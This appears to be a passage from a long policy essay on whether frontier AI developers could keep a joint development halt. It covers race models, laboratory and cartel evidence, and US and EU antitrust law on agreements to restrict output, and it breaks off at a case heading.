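A joint halt would have its own ambiguous signals, such as a jump in a data center's electricity use or an unexpectedly good product update. If such signals have a 5% chance of causing a false alarm each month, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 46%. Green and Porter's firms recover from a breakdown because a few months of low prices do no lasting harm, but a few months of racing might produce the system the halt was meant to prevent.

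The result depends on the firms having only one crude public signal and being unable to single out an offender. A well-designed halt could avoid both limitations. An adjudicator with access to a suspect's records could investigate an alarm before anyone resumed work, then penalize only the company responsible.

### What makes companies race

A model of the race helps explain why the temptation to cheat is stronger in some industries than in others. The best-known model for AI is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum m, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't work as intended, there is a disaster.

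Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. Suppose there are n identical teams, and none knows any team's skill, including its own. If one team gives up a small amount of safety, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by m, and winning instead of losing is worth se, where s is the safety level. But the risk of disaster also rises in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance at s = m/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − m/(en), or zero if m is at least en.

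With five teams, m = 2 and e = 1, that probability is 60%. Halving the enmity reduces it to 20%. With only two teams, it is zero even at full enmity.

Surprisingly, giving teams more information about skill can raise the risk. For two teams with m = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give no risk if neither team knows anyone's skill, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A team that sees a close rival behind it cuts safety to stay ahead.

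More information can make the race in *Racing to the Precipice* more dangerous, although it helps in the repeated game. The results differ because the paper's teams choose once and have no agreement to enforce, so they can use information only to judge how close the race is. Under a joint halt, rivals need to know whether the others have stopped, which an auditor could in principle report without revealing how capable anyone's models are.

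The model also assumes that the race has a finish line and that safety always slows development. Askell and colleagues point out that AI may instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead, and that being first is not always an advantage. When it isn't, companies have less reason to race.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), also find that more competitors mean more danger, but for a different reason. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) even though achieving it has negative expected value. Mergers and binding commitments can help in some versions of the model. These results support a joint halt, but they also support a more concentrated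 industry, which antitrust authorities are meant to resist.

### Promises that depend on a rival's promise

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, identify five changes that make cooperation more likely. They define cooperation as spending enough on safety while still competing, which is less than a halt, but the same reasoning applies. Three of the changes involve payoffs in the table above: a larger benefit when everyone cooperates (C), a smaller gain from cheating (D) and a worse outcome when nobody cooperates (P). The other two are more trust, meaning a higher probability that the rival will cooperate, and less exposure, meaning a smaller loss to a company that cooperates alone.

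Trust in a rival and the risk of stopping alone matter most to a company that prefers to stop if its rival does. Suppose the company earns 6 if both stop, 5 if it continues while the rival stops, 2 if both continue and 0 if it stops alone. Stopping is then the better choice only if the company thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to stop. If a government contract or a shared fund raised the payoff from stopping alone to 1, that threshold would fall to one-half. But if continuing while the rival stops earned 10, continuing would be the better choice in a single game, however much the company trusted its rival.

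Some executives have said they want to stop if others do. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he said, "I think so" (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms advance until they choose to stop, and cannot restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain level of danger, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will stop too. If each learns of the other's stop very slowly, both may race until disaster is certain. If they learn faster but still imperfectly, each would prefer to stop only after confirming that the other has.

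Modest improvements in monitoring can do harm when firms have only moderate trust in each other. If each firm learns somewhat sooner whether the other has stopped, it loses less by waiting for the other to go first, so both may wait when they would otherwise have stopped immediately. Even faster monitoring restores the immediate stop. Conditional promises should therefore take effect together. If Anthropic promises to stop once OpenAI has proved that it has stopped, and OpenAI promises the same in return, neither will stop, even if both are sincere. A shared auditor could collect the promises and set one date for everyone to stop.

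A real company that stops development could restart the next day. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops the simplifying assumption that a stop is permanent and lets its two firms change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of the fastest possible speed of development. There is no danger as long as the most advanced AI model stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits.

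The firms' choice depends on how dangerous it is to go beyond that point. Let a be the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own capability, b the rate at which they shrink with its rival's, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(a − b), lasting restraint fails and the firms race. If it is above (1 − g)a, racing regardless of the danger no longer makes sense, and the firms can keep to the speed of safety research. Between these boundaries, either outcome can occur. With a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If g rises to 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because the firms give up much less by keeping to the speed of safety research.

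The paper also considers a firm that races in secret. If rivals see its progress only after a delay of L, it gains a permanent lead of L(1 − g). With g at one-half, a six-month delay gives a lead worth three months of full-speed progress. In most of the middle range, restraint therefore lasts only if the delay is below some limit. At a high enough hazard, restraint can last regardless of the delay, because the danger itself deters cheating. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay, which would matter most in the middle range.

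Gan is less optimistic that danger will deter cheating, mainly because of a different assumption about risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the most advanced system determines the risk, so a lone cheater faces as much danger as it would in a full race. In Gan's main example, the chance of catastrophe is 20% if one country advances alone and 40% if two race, so cheating is safer than racing and remains tempting. Which assumption is more realistic depends on whether one careless developer is enough to cause a disaster. Both models also omit important factors. In Fudenberg and Koh's, safety research advances at the same rate whatever the firms spend on it, and neither model includes anyone outside the agreement.

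### Outsiders

An outsider can weaken a halt even if every member is honest. As it catches up, it takes customers from the members, which lowers C, their payoff from keeping the halt. In the original example, if C drops from 6 to 5, cheating must be detected within 4 months instead of 6, and if C drops to 4, within 2 months. Members may then start to cheat on an agreement they previously kept without difficulty.

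How long members can wait depends partly on their lead. Axios reported in July that Chinese models with open weights, which anyone can download, were closing the gap, but it gave no figure. Gan assumes a leader is four to eight months ahead of a follower, based on the AI Futures Project's judgment rather than a measurement. Companies on both sides may also have better models than the ones they release, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

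A halt can last longer than the leader's head start. Followers advance partly through their own research and partly through diffusion, which is learning from what the leader has already done. Once the leader stops, followers have less and less left to learn. Gan calculates that the time to catch up is the lead multiplied by (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u, where u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. If diffusion accounts for about 80% of the follower's progress at that point, the multiplier is 2, so a four-month lead allows a halt of about eight months. If the follower relies entirely on its own research, the multiplier is 1.

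Gan derived the 80%, which nobody has measured, by assuming that a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. The AI Futures Project makes the same judgment. The formula also holds the follower's own research speed constant, but that speed could rise during a halt if customers, investors and frustrated researchers moved to companies still advancing. Followers could also keep learning from the leaders' existing models, which would stay on sale.

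A follower inside the agreement creates a similar problem, because it could break out later. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a secret program that starts later needs less time to catch up. In Gan's main scenario, where computing power doubles every six months, catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years, even though the visible gap stays the same. The two countries need more monitoring as this time shrinks, and after about 19 months of the pause the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, but the time needed to catch up shrinks regardless of the payoffs. A long halt would therefore need inspections that become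 faster over time, or a limit on new computing power.

In Gan's example, the minimum level of monitoring that deters cheating has only a 32% chance of discovering a secret program before it catches up. That risk makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheats anyway will probably succeed.

If the follower stays outside the agreement and races, the choice of pacing rule also matters. Gan simulated a rule that makes a company's researchers use older models, which resembles the wait Amodei wants before a new model may help build its successor. When the leader was considered alone, the rule reduced its risk of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 68%. With a follower racing, the rule raised the global risk from 80% to 87%, because it slowed the leader most at high levels of capability, where the less careful follower could then catch up. These percentages come from a very pessimistic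 scenario in which the follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate. A rule that spread the delay more evenly did better.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states choosing between racing and pausing, and treats the gap in their capabilities as essential. The state that is ahead may be able to pause from a position of strength, while the one behind is tempted to cut corners to catch up. An offer that suits the leader may therefore not persuade the state that is behind, which is the one an agreement most needs to include.

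Members could instead make it costly to stay outside, as the US tobacco settlement did for cigarette makers that had not signed, or they could slow the outsider down. In Gan's scenario, halving the rate of diffusion adds 2.9 months to the time a follower needs to catch up, while halving the growth of its research capacity adds 1.3 months. Better protection of the leaders' methods might therefore delay an outsider more than limits on its supply of new chips would, though such protection would have much less effect on an outsider that already relied mostly on its own research.

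## Experiments and cartel records: how often such agreements hold

Game theory shows when keeping an agreement is in each party's interest, but people do not always act in their own interest. Laboratory experiments show how volunteers behave when their money depends on joint restraint, and cartel records show how long companies have kept agreements that each could profit from breaking.

### When nobody knows where the danger starts

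In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, into groups of ten that had to avoid a shared catastrophe. Each student could buy up to 20 poker chips for a common pool, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member of the group, whoever had bought it. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but the pledges were not binding.

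When the students knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight of ten groups reached it. The other two failed because one student in each gave far less than promised. Ten more groups knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, and all ten succeeded. For the last 20 groups, a computerized spinning wheel picked a threshold between 100 and 200 chips after the students had contributed. All 20 suffered the loss. Their members had pledged almost 16 chips each on average, slightly more than students in the other groups, but gave only about eight.

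Students have less reason to contribute when the threshold is uncertain. If a group is exactly on course for a known threshold, a student who keeps back one €1 chip causes everyone, including himself, to lose €15. If the threshold is instead somewhere between 100 and 200 and the group is on course for 200, keeping back a chip saves him €0.95, because he also gives up his own five-cent return. It raises the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, which costs him €0.15 on average. Every other student has the same incentive, so the pool shrinks.

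This also predicts how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. The expected cost of keeping back a chip is €15 divided by the width of the range, so it falls below €0.95 once the range is wider than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested ranges narrower and wider than this in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*.

| Possible thresholds | Results for ten groups | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
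|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 avoided the loss | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 were certain to avoid it, and the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None avoided it, though one had a 7% chance | 18% |

The results in the first and last rows match those of 2012 exactly, so they probably come from the same groups rather than a replication. The three middle rows are the new evidence. They show an abrupt change, from frequent success to complete failure when the range widened by five chips at each end.

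For AI, the threshold would be the level of capability at which developers lose control of a model, and nobody knows where that is. A company deciding whether to train for one more month can reasonably think that the month adds only a little risk. Developers choose the agreement's trigger themselves, so they can make it as exact as they like. A vague trigger, like the "critical" tier that left experts unsure about the Hugging Face break-in, adds a second uncertainty, because nobody can tell when a rival has gone too far. An exact trigger removes only this second uncertainty. Everyone would know that disaster does not begin precisely at the agreed line, so fear of disaster would not keep a company from stepping slightly over it. The agreement would therefore have to penalize any crossing of the line. Barrett and Dannenberg reach a similar conclusion about the climate, and point to the trade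 restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* cites evidence that groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none.

The groups that did not know the size of their loss still succeeded, which suggests that developers can cooperate without agreeing on how bad a disaster would be, though they probably do need to agree that one is likely. In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues gave groups of six students €40 each and ten rounds in which to pay a total of €120 into a common account. If a group fell short, its members lost their remaining money with a probability they knew in advance. When that probability was 90%, five groups out of ten reached the target. At 50% one did, and at 10% none did. A company whose leaders put the chance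 of catastrophe at a few percent is in a position much like that of the 10% groups, unless they think the loss would be enormous.

### People and AI models in a simulated race

In a more recent experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), people recruited online were paired as rival companies in a simplified AI race, and 340 of them finished. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won a prize worth £2. A winner who had played Unsafe could lose everything, and the probability of this rose with the share of Unsafe rounds, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

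The two researchers had expected people to play more safely under a maximum risk of 90% than under one of 60%, but they found no difference. The rival's last move was the best predictor of an Unsafe choice. In one of their statistical models, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. The analysis was exploratory and does not prove that one move caused the next, but it fits the common claim that companies cut corners because others do.

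The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often after a round in which both had played Safe, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimated effect is in the opposite direction.

People also raced when it was a poor strategy. At a maximum risk of 90%, the best strategy in a simplified version of the game is to start Safe and then copy the rival. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) puts the predicted rate of Unsafe play at about 2% of rounds, but the volunteers chose Unsafe frequently. Changing the payoffs to make restraint rational may therefore not be enough to produce it, at least among strangers who cannot talk to each other.

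Pham and colleagues had AI models play the same race. Over the first five rounds, humans chose Unsafe 56% of the time, while the models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. These results are hard to interpret. In a separate check, a small older model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. For now, AI players are a poor substitute for people, let alone companies.

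Neither study tested a joint halt. The players saw every move their rival made but had no way to agree to slow down. The danger also threatened only the winner, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone. Fernández Domingos and Han list monitoring, commitment and coordinated slowdown among the things to test next.

All these volunteers were playing for small sums. The bonus in the race was at most £5, and a student in Magdeburg might lose €15, while an AI developer could lose its company. The volunteers also had no shareholders, lawyers or reputation to protect. Such experiments can still isolate a cause. Barrett and Dannenberg changed only the uncertainty about the threshold, and cooperation collapsed. That is good evidence that the mechanism is real, but we can't infer from it how likely Anthropic and OpenAI would be to keep a promise to each other.

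### Noisy signals and informers

Barrett and Dannenberg's students played once, so nobody had a chance to punish a broken pledge. In *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy* (2009), Masaki Aoyagi and Guillaume Fréchette had volunteers play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with only a noisy signal of what had happened in each round. The volunteers cooperated less as the signal became noisier. Green and Porter's theory predicts an effect in this direction, and the result means that a halt would depend on the accuracy of its inspectors as well as their speed.

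Antitrust authorities, by contrast, want agreements between competitors to fail. One of their best tools is leniency, a reduced penalty for the first cartel member to confess. In *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (2012), Maria Bigoni and colleagues let volunteers form price-fixing cartels in the laboratory under several sets of rules. Leniency discouraged people from forming cartels, but those that still formed were more stable. When the experimenters paid a reward for reporting cartels, volunteers systematically reported them, and prices fell.

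*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) attributes a surge in US prosecutions of international cartels mainly to the government's expansion of its leniency program in 1993.

Leniency could help or hurt a joint halt. If the first person to report secret training received a reward, a developer that cheated would have to trust every engineer who knew. But if the halt were a private pact that might be illegal, the existing antitrust leniency program would give each company a reason to report the pact itself before another member did.

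### How long cartels last

Levenstein and Suslow's review covers nine collections of cartels, the earliest dating from the nineteenth century. The average lifespan ranged from 3.7 to 10 years across the collections, and a typical cartel lasted about five. Many cartels broke up within a year, but 12% to 37%, depending on the collection, lasted more than ten years. An attempt to fix the price of aluminum phosphide, a pesticide, lasted from January to November 1990. The De Beers diamond cartel lasted a century before it first broke down.

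Five years is longer than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain, but the figure is uncertain and may overstate how well cartels worked. Much of the evidence comes from cartels that prosecutors caught, and nobody knows how these differ from the ones that escaped. The figure could be too high, because cartels that fell apart within weeks may have left no trace, or too low, because cartels that never broke down may still be secret. Some cartels also existed on paper for years with little effect on prices. A joint halt could decay in the same way, with every company remaining a member but continuing its work.

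The largest difference between a cartel and a safety halt is that a cartel makes its members richer while it lasts. A halt might do so too if it saved companies the cost of training new models, but it could just as easily lose them customers and investors. On money alone, a halt should be more fragile than a cartel. But its members might fear what they had agreed not to build, and they could work openly with outside inspectors if the law allowed it. Official support seems to help agreements last. Among the nine collections, the one with the longest average duration, ten years, consists of 40 Japanese export cartels that were legal and actively backed by the state.

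### What breaks them up

Levenstein and Suslow find that cartels fail most often because new competitors enter the market or because members cannot agree on how to adjust the deal when conditions change, rather than because members cheat. Entry becomes more likely the longer a cartel lasts, because outsiders have more time to respond to its high prices. Both problems would be serious for AI developers. Outsiders could use a halt to catch up, and the technology changes so quickly that members would have to renegotiate the terms constantly.

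Cartels that last have usually built an organization to manage their agreement. In the citric acid cartel of the 1990s, senior executives known as "the masters" set the broad terms, and lower-level "sherpas" ran it from day to day. Members shared monthly sales figures, and a company that exceeded its quota had to buy citric acid the next year from a member that had fallen short. Several European cartels sent their figures to Fides, a Swiss company that returned only the combined totals. A shared auditor could do much the same for AI developers.

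Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, examined 81 international cartels that US or European authorities had convicted since 1990. About a third had a scheme for compensating members whose sales differed from the plan, and those cartels were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up. "Cartels that have to punish are not stable cartels," Levenstein and Suslow write. Cartels were also at risk when a member was close to bankruptcy, because that member could not wait for the rewards of cooperation.

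This need not contradict the theory that the threat of punishment holds an agreement together, because a threat that works never has to be carried out, and a cartel that is already failing has more cheating to retaliate against. The 2006 review also cites earlier work by Suslow in which cartels lasted longer if their members had agreed on penalties in advance. For a joint halt, a fine agreed in advance would then be a better penalty than a return to racing. Compensation might matter even more, because a company whose next model is nearly ready loses much more from a halt than one that has just released a model. The others could offset this loss by sharing computing power or revenue with it.

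Such comparisons can also be biased because companies choose their own arrangements. A cartel whose members distrust one another has the most need to exchange data and make compensating payments, and it may collapse early anyway. Zhou, an economist, studied these practices in 135 cartels that the European Commission had discovered since 1980. In a simple comparison, the practices had no significant relation to how long a cartel lasted. Once Zhou corrected for which cartels had chosen to use them, the practices appeared to make cartels last longer.

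Many cartels that break down form again, and in some industries each new cartel lasts longer than the previous one as members learn how to run it. Potash producers formed eight successive cartels from 1877 on, the shortest lasting one year and the longest 20. AI developers might not have the chance to learn this way, because a dangerous model that one of them built during a failed halt would still exist when they tried again.

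## Court decisions: when antitrust law forbids rivals to hold back together

Many of the cartels in these records came to light only because an antitrust authority prosecuted them. The main US law against such agreements, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, declares illegal "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade." Almost any business contract restrains trade a little, so since 1911 the Supreme Court has read the law as forbidding only unreasonable restraints. A judge ruling on a joint halt would therefore ask whether the companies had agreed to it and, if so, whether it was unreasonable.

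### What counts as an agreement

Rivals can form an illegal agreement without signing anything or even meeting. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named all of them as recipients. He asked them to stop cheaper theaters from showing their films for less than 25 cents, and they largely did. Nobody proved that the distributors had talked to one another, but the Supreme Court found a conspiracy because each had known that the plan called for joint action and had taken part.

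Rivals do not violate antitrust law merely by acting alike. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers sued the regional telephone companies for staying out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court held that the complaint should be dismissed because each company had its own reasons to stay out and the customers had alleged no facts that pointed to an agreement.

If Anthropic and OpenAI each stopped training after the same frightening accident, each for its own reasons, they would be in the same position as the telephone companies. A company that offers to stop if its rivals do takes a greater legal risk, because a rival might accept. Even an offer that nobody accepts can lead to charges under a separate law, the Federal Trade Commission Act. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled charges against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, which had used a call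 with investors to offer its only rival an end to their price war. That offer had much the same form as the conditional promises that game theory recommends.

A pact could also break the law on the day the companies sign it, before the halt has done any harm. Felstead quotes the Justice Department's manual for criminal cases, under which the agreement itself is the offense and prosecutors need not prove that anyone carried it out.

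### Two ways of judging a restraint

Once a court has found an agreement, the outcome depends heavily on which test the court applies. The per se rule allows no justification. Courts reserve it for a few kinds of agreement between competitors that they expect to be harmful almost every time, chiefly agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which requires the plaintiff to first show substantial harm to competition. The defendants can then point to benefits for competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a milder restraint would have achieved them. Courts use a shortened version of this test, the "quick look," for restraints that are unusual but obviously suspicious.

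A joint halt restricts output in a fairly literal sense. The best-known statement of the law on output limits comes from *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about college football. In the early 1980s, the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA) limited how many games could be televised and how often any one team could appear in them. Two universities with popular teams, Oklahoma and Georgia, sued. The Supreme Court wrote that price-fixing and output limits between competitors are "ordinarily condemned as a matter of law."

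The Court nevertheless applied the rule of reason, because a sports league cannot exist unless its members agree on some things, such as the size of the field and the number of players. Even under this milder test, the NCAA lost by seven votes to two. Felstead notes that courts may also decline to use the per se rule when they have little experience with a type of arrangement. AI developers could make this argument, since no court has ruled on a halt to a dangerous capability. It would be harder for them to argue that their product depends on agreement between rivals, because people can already buy AI models without one.

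### Safety as a defense

Under the rule of reason, the developers would presumably argue that their halt protects the public. The National Society of Professional Engineers made a similar argument in the 1970s to defend its ban on competitive bidding, which forbade members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that engineers who had to bid low would design less carefully, and that badly designed buildings and bridges could kill people.

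In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court called the argument that competition itself is harmful a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act's central policy. It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition generally produces better results, so defendants may show that their restraint helps competition but not that competition is harmful. It added that an exception for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the statute. This is a problem for AI developers, whose whole case for a halt is that competition pushes them to build dangerous systems too quickly.

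Later decisions have mostly gone the same way. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), a unanimous Court refused to excuse restraints on the ground that they served important social aims beyond competition. A federal appeals court had been more receptive in *United States v. Brown University* (1993). The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the Ivy League universities had agreed not to outbid one another with financial aid. MIT said this left more money for poor students, and the appeals court told the trial judge to consider that benefit properly. But MIT could connect its social aim to competition, since more students could afford to choose among more universities. AI developers would need a similar connection, and might argue that customers want models they can trust or that a catastrophe would destroy the market for everyone.

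Felstead sees some merit in the argument that frontier AI is different in kind. The possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who have bought nothing from the companies, so a court might be more lenient toward a monitored pause that begins only when a model fails a test. But he does not expect judges to readily accept that competition is too dangerous for a particular industry. The engineers' rule also applied to every job, however routine, while a halt could cover one capability for a limited time, and this difference might help the developers.

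### Who can bring a case

Developers could be sued over a halt even if the federal administration supports it. The Justice Department and the FTC bring civil antitrust cases, and only the Justice Department can prosecute crimes under the Sherman Act. But state attorneys general can also sue, either in federal court on behalf of their residents or under their states' antitrust laws, and businesses and individuals can sue for their losses. According to the FTC's guide, which Felstead quotes, businesses and individuals bring most antitrust suits. A new administration could also challenge a halt that its predecessor had left alone.

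Private plaintiffs who win receive three times their loss, known as treble damages. Suppose that 10 million people pay $20 a month for an AI service, and a jury decides that an illegal slowdown reduced its value by 5%. The loss over a year is $120 million, so the award would be $360 million. Each company in the conspiracy is liable for the whole amount and cannot force the others to pay a share. A small developer that joined a halt with Google could in principle owe the damages for Google's customers as well as its own.

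### The carmakers and the smog

The nearest American parallel to a joint halt is a case about smog-reducing equipment for cars, a technology nobody thought dangerous. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to hold back this equipment. Under a 1955 agreement, they shared their patents on it free of charge. The government said they had also agreed not to compete in developing it and to install it only on dates that suited them all.

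Events in California made the charge easier to believe. In 1964 the carmakers told the state that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. A few months later California approved devices from independent manufacturers, so the law would require controls on the 1966 models. The carmakers then met the earlier deadline with their own equipment.

*United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association* ended in the fall of 1969 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court approves and can enforce. The companies admitted nothing but promised not to restrain one another's work on pollution controls, and to let anyone use the patents they had shared without paying royalties. Because no judge decided whether the original agreement was illegal, the decree does not bind later courts, but it shows that the Justice Department regarded a joint delay in technology as a violation even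 without an agreement on prices. The case is also a warning for AI developers who want to share safety research, since an agreement to share a technology can easily become an agreement about when to use it.

### Article 101 and the European carmakers

A halt among American companies that sell in Europe would also have to comply with Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It prohibits agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition within the EU, and specifically lists those that "limit or control" technical development. It also covers "concerted practices," in which companies knowingly coordinate without reaching a full agreement. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. An agreement can be exempt if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition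 no more than necessary and does not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. A halt that included every leading developer would have difficulty meeting the last condition, although a halt that left some out would be much less useful.

In July 2021 the Commission applied Article 101 to Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group. Their diesel cars used a fluid called AdBlue to remove nitrogen oxides from the exhaust, and a bigger tank allowed more thorough cleaning between refills. At technical meetings over more than five years, the companies agreed on tank sizes and how far a car should travel on one filling. The Commission found that they had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required, but had avoided competing to do so.

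The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler would have owed about €727 million but paid nothing because it had reported the cartel. The Commission reduced the fines by 20% because it had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development. A second group of companies could hardly expect the same discount. The Commission also told the carmakers which parts of their cooperation were acceptable, including a common design for the AdBlue filler neck and joint work on dosing software. AI developers could probably agree on a common method of testing models with similarly low legal risk. An agreement not to build a better model would be much closer to the conduct the Commission punished.

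### Slowing a dangerous technology instead of a safe one

Both groups of carmakers held back equipment that made their products less harmful, while AI developers would hold back models that might do great harm. This difference favors the developers, but antitrust law gives it less weight than most people would, because courts mainly ask how an agreement affected competition and customers. Judged only by what customers lose, a halt could look worse than the smog agreement. A subscriber to an AI service usually wants a better model, while a driver gains little from the cleaning equipment on his own car, since the cleaner air goes to everyone, and he may pay more for the car.

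The Commission has occasionally counted benefits to people outside the market. In 1999 it approved an agreement in which nearly all of Europe's washing machine manufacturers stopped making their least efficient models. It estimated that the benefit to society from lower emissions was more than seven times the extra cost of the more efficient machines. This case resembles a halt more closely than either carmaker case does, because competitors jointly withdrew products that harmed third parties. But buyers also saved money overall through lower electricity bills, and energy consumption is easy to measure, whereas nobody can yet do the same calculation for a halt to AI research.

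Safe and dangerous technology are also harder to tell apart in AI than in cars. A model that finds flaws in software helps people defend networks as well as attack them, and a general halt to training would delay both uses. A halt limited to one well-defined capability would be easier to distinguish from the carmakers' agreements than a halt to all frontier training. Even then, a court would ask who had decided that the capability was dangerous, since the engineers had sincerely described low bids as a danger too.

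### The legal risk of each design

Felstead applies American law to the four versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, which range from a voluntary pause to a legal requirement. The voluntary version carries little risk as long as each company decides independently. If executives call one another before their companies announce pauses, a plaintiff could use those calls to argue that the companies had agreed to pause.

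OpenAI's charter makes a one-sided promise to stop competing with another project and start assisting it. OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing, but assisting the project presumably requires the other company's consent. Felstead thinks that the promise, once the two companies put it into practice, could count as an agreement to restrict output.

Felstead considers a formal pact between companies much riskier, because it is an open promise among competitors to limit research and supply. Antitrust plaintiffs usually struggle to prove that an agreement existed, but a well-designed pact would itself prove it, a problem he calls "the real quagmire." Some of the features that helped cartels last would add to the legal risk. If the other developers paid a company whose model was nearly ready to wait, the payments would look like those of a classic cartel, and notices about failed tests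 could reveal when a rival had planned to release its next product.

Courts generally will not enforce an agreement that violates antitrust law, even if nobody outside it has sued, and Article 101 makes such agreements void. A developer that broke an illegal pact could therefore refuse to pay the agreed fine by arguing that the pact was illegal, leaving the other members with the legal risk of having joined but no enforceable contract.

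Felstead thinks the scheme is easier to defend if each company contracts only with a shared auditor. But the separate contracts may not help much. The Texas cinema manager also dealt with each distributor separately, and the Supreme Court still found a conspiracy because each distributor knew what the others were being asked to do. Under the scheme, company B must stop when company A's model fails, so B's contract makes sense only if A has signed one too.

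The companies could lower the antitrust risk by having the auditor stop only the developer whose own model had failed. Each company's promise would then concern its own product and resemble an ordinary safety certificate, though rivals that jointly chose the test could still face the questions courts ask about standard-setting bodies. But if only A's model failed, A would have to stop while B continued, which is the problem the scheme was meant to solve.

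A pause required by law carries no antitrust risk, so the lawful designs are at the two ends of Felstead's ranking, where companies either make no agreement or act under a law passed by Congress. Companies could set up the designs in between together without new legislation, but they would have to seek some form of antitrust clearance if they wanted protection.

### Whether the risk is overstated

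Felstead concedes that most safety cooperation is probably legal. He thinks companies could test one another's models, share accident reports and build models together for safety research without serious trouble, and that a court would probably uphold most of these arrangements under the rule of reason if someone sued. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. Investigations are also expensive, so the authorities have to choose their cases. Altman evidently thought at least some coordination on safety could begin without an exemption.

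This is persuasive for testing and for sharing information, but a halt is different because companies promise not to produce something. Felstead is optimistic about cooperation in general but warns that an agreement to pause could be illegal per se. The two views are compatible, and quoting only one can make the law seem much clearer than it is.

The risk may also deter companies that would eventually win. Felstead points out that the immediate question for a company's chief lawyer is whether the company wants to spend years in litigation, with treble damages at stake and further class actions likely to follow. Plaintiffs can also ask for an injunction, which could end the halt early. This matters even to a company willing to risk a large damages award to avoid a catastrophe, because it could otherwise expect to complete a six-month halt long before a final judgment.

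### Buist v. Anthropic

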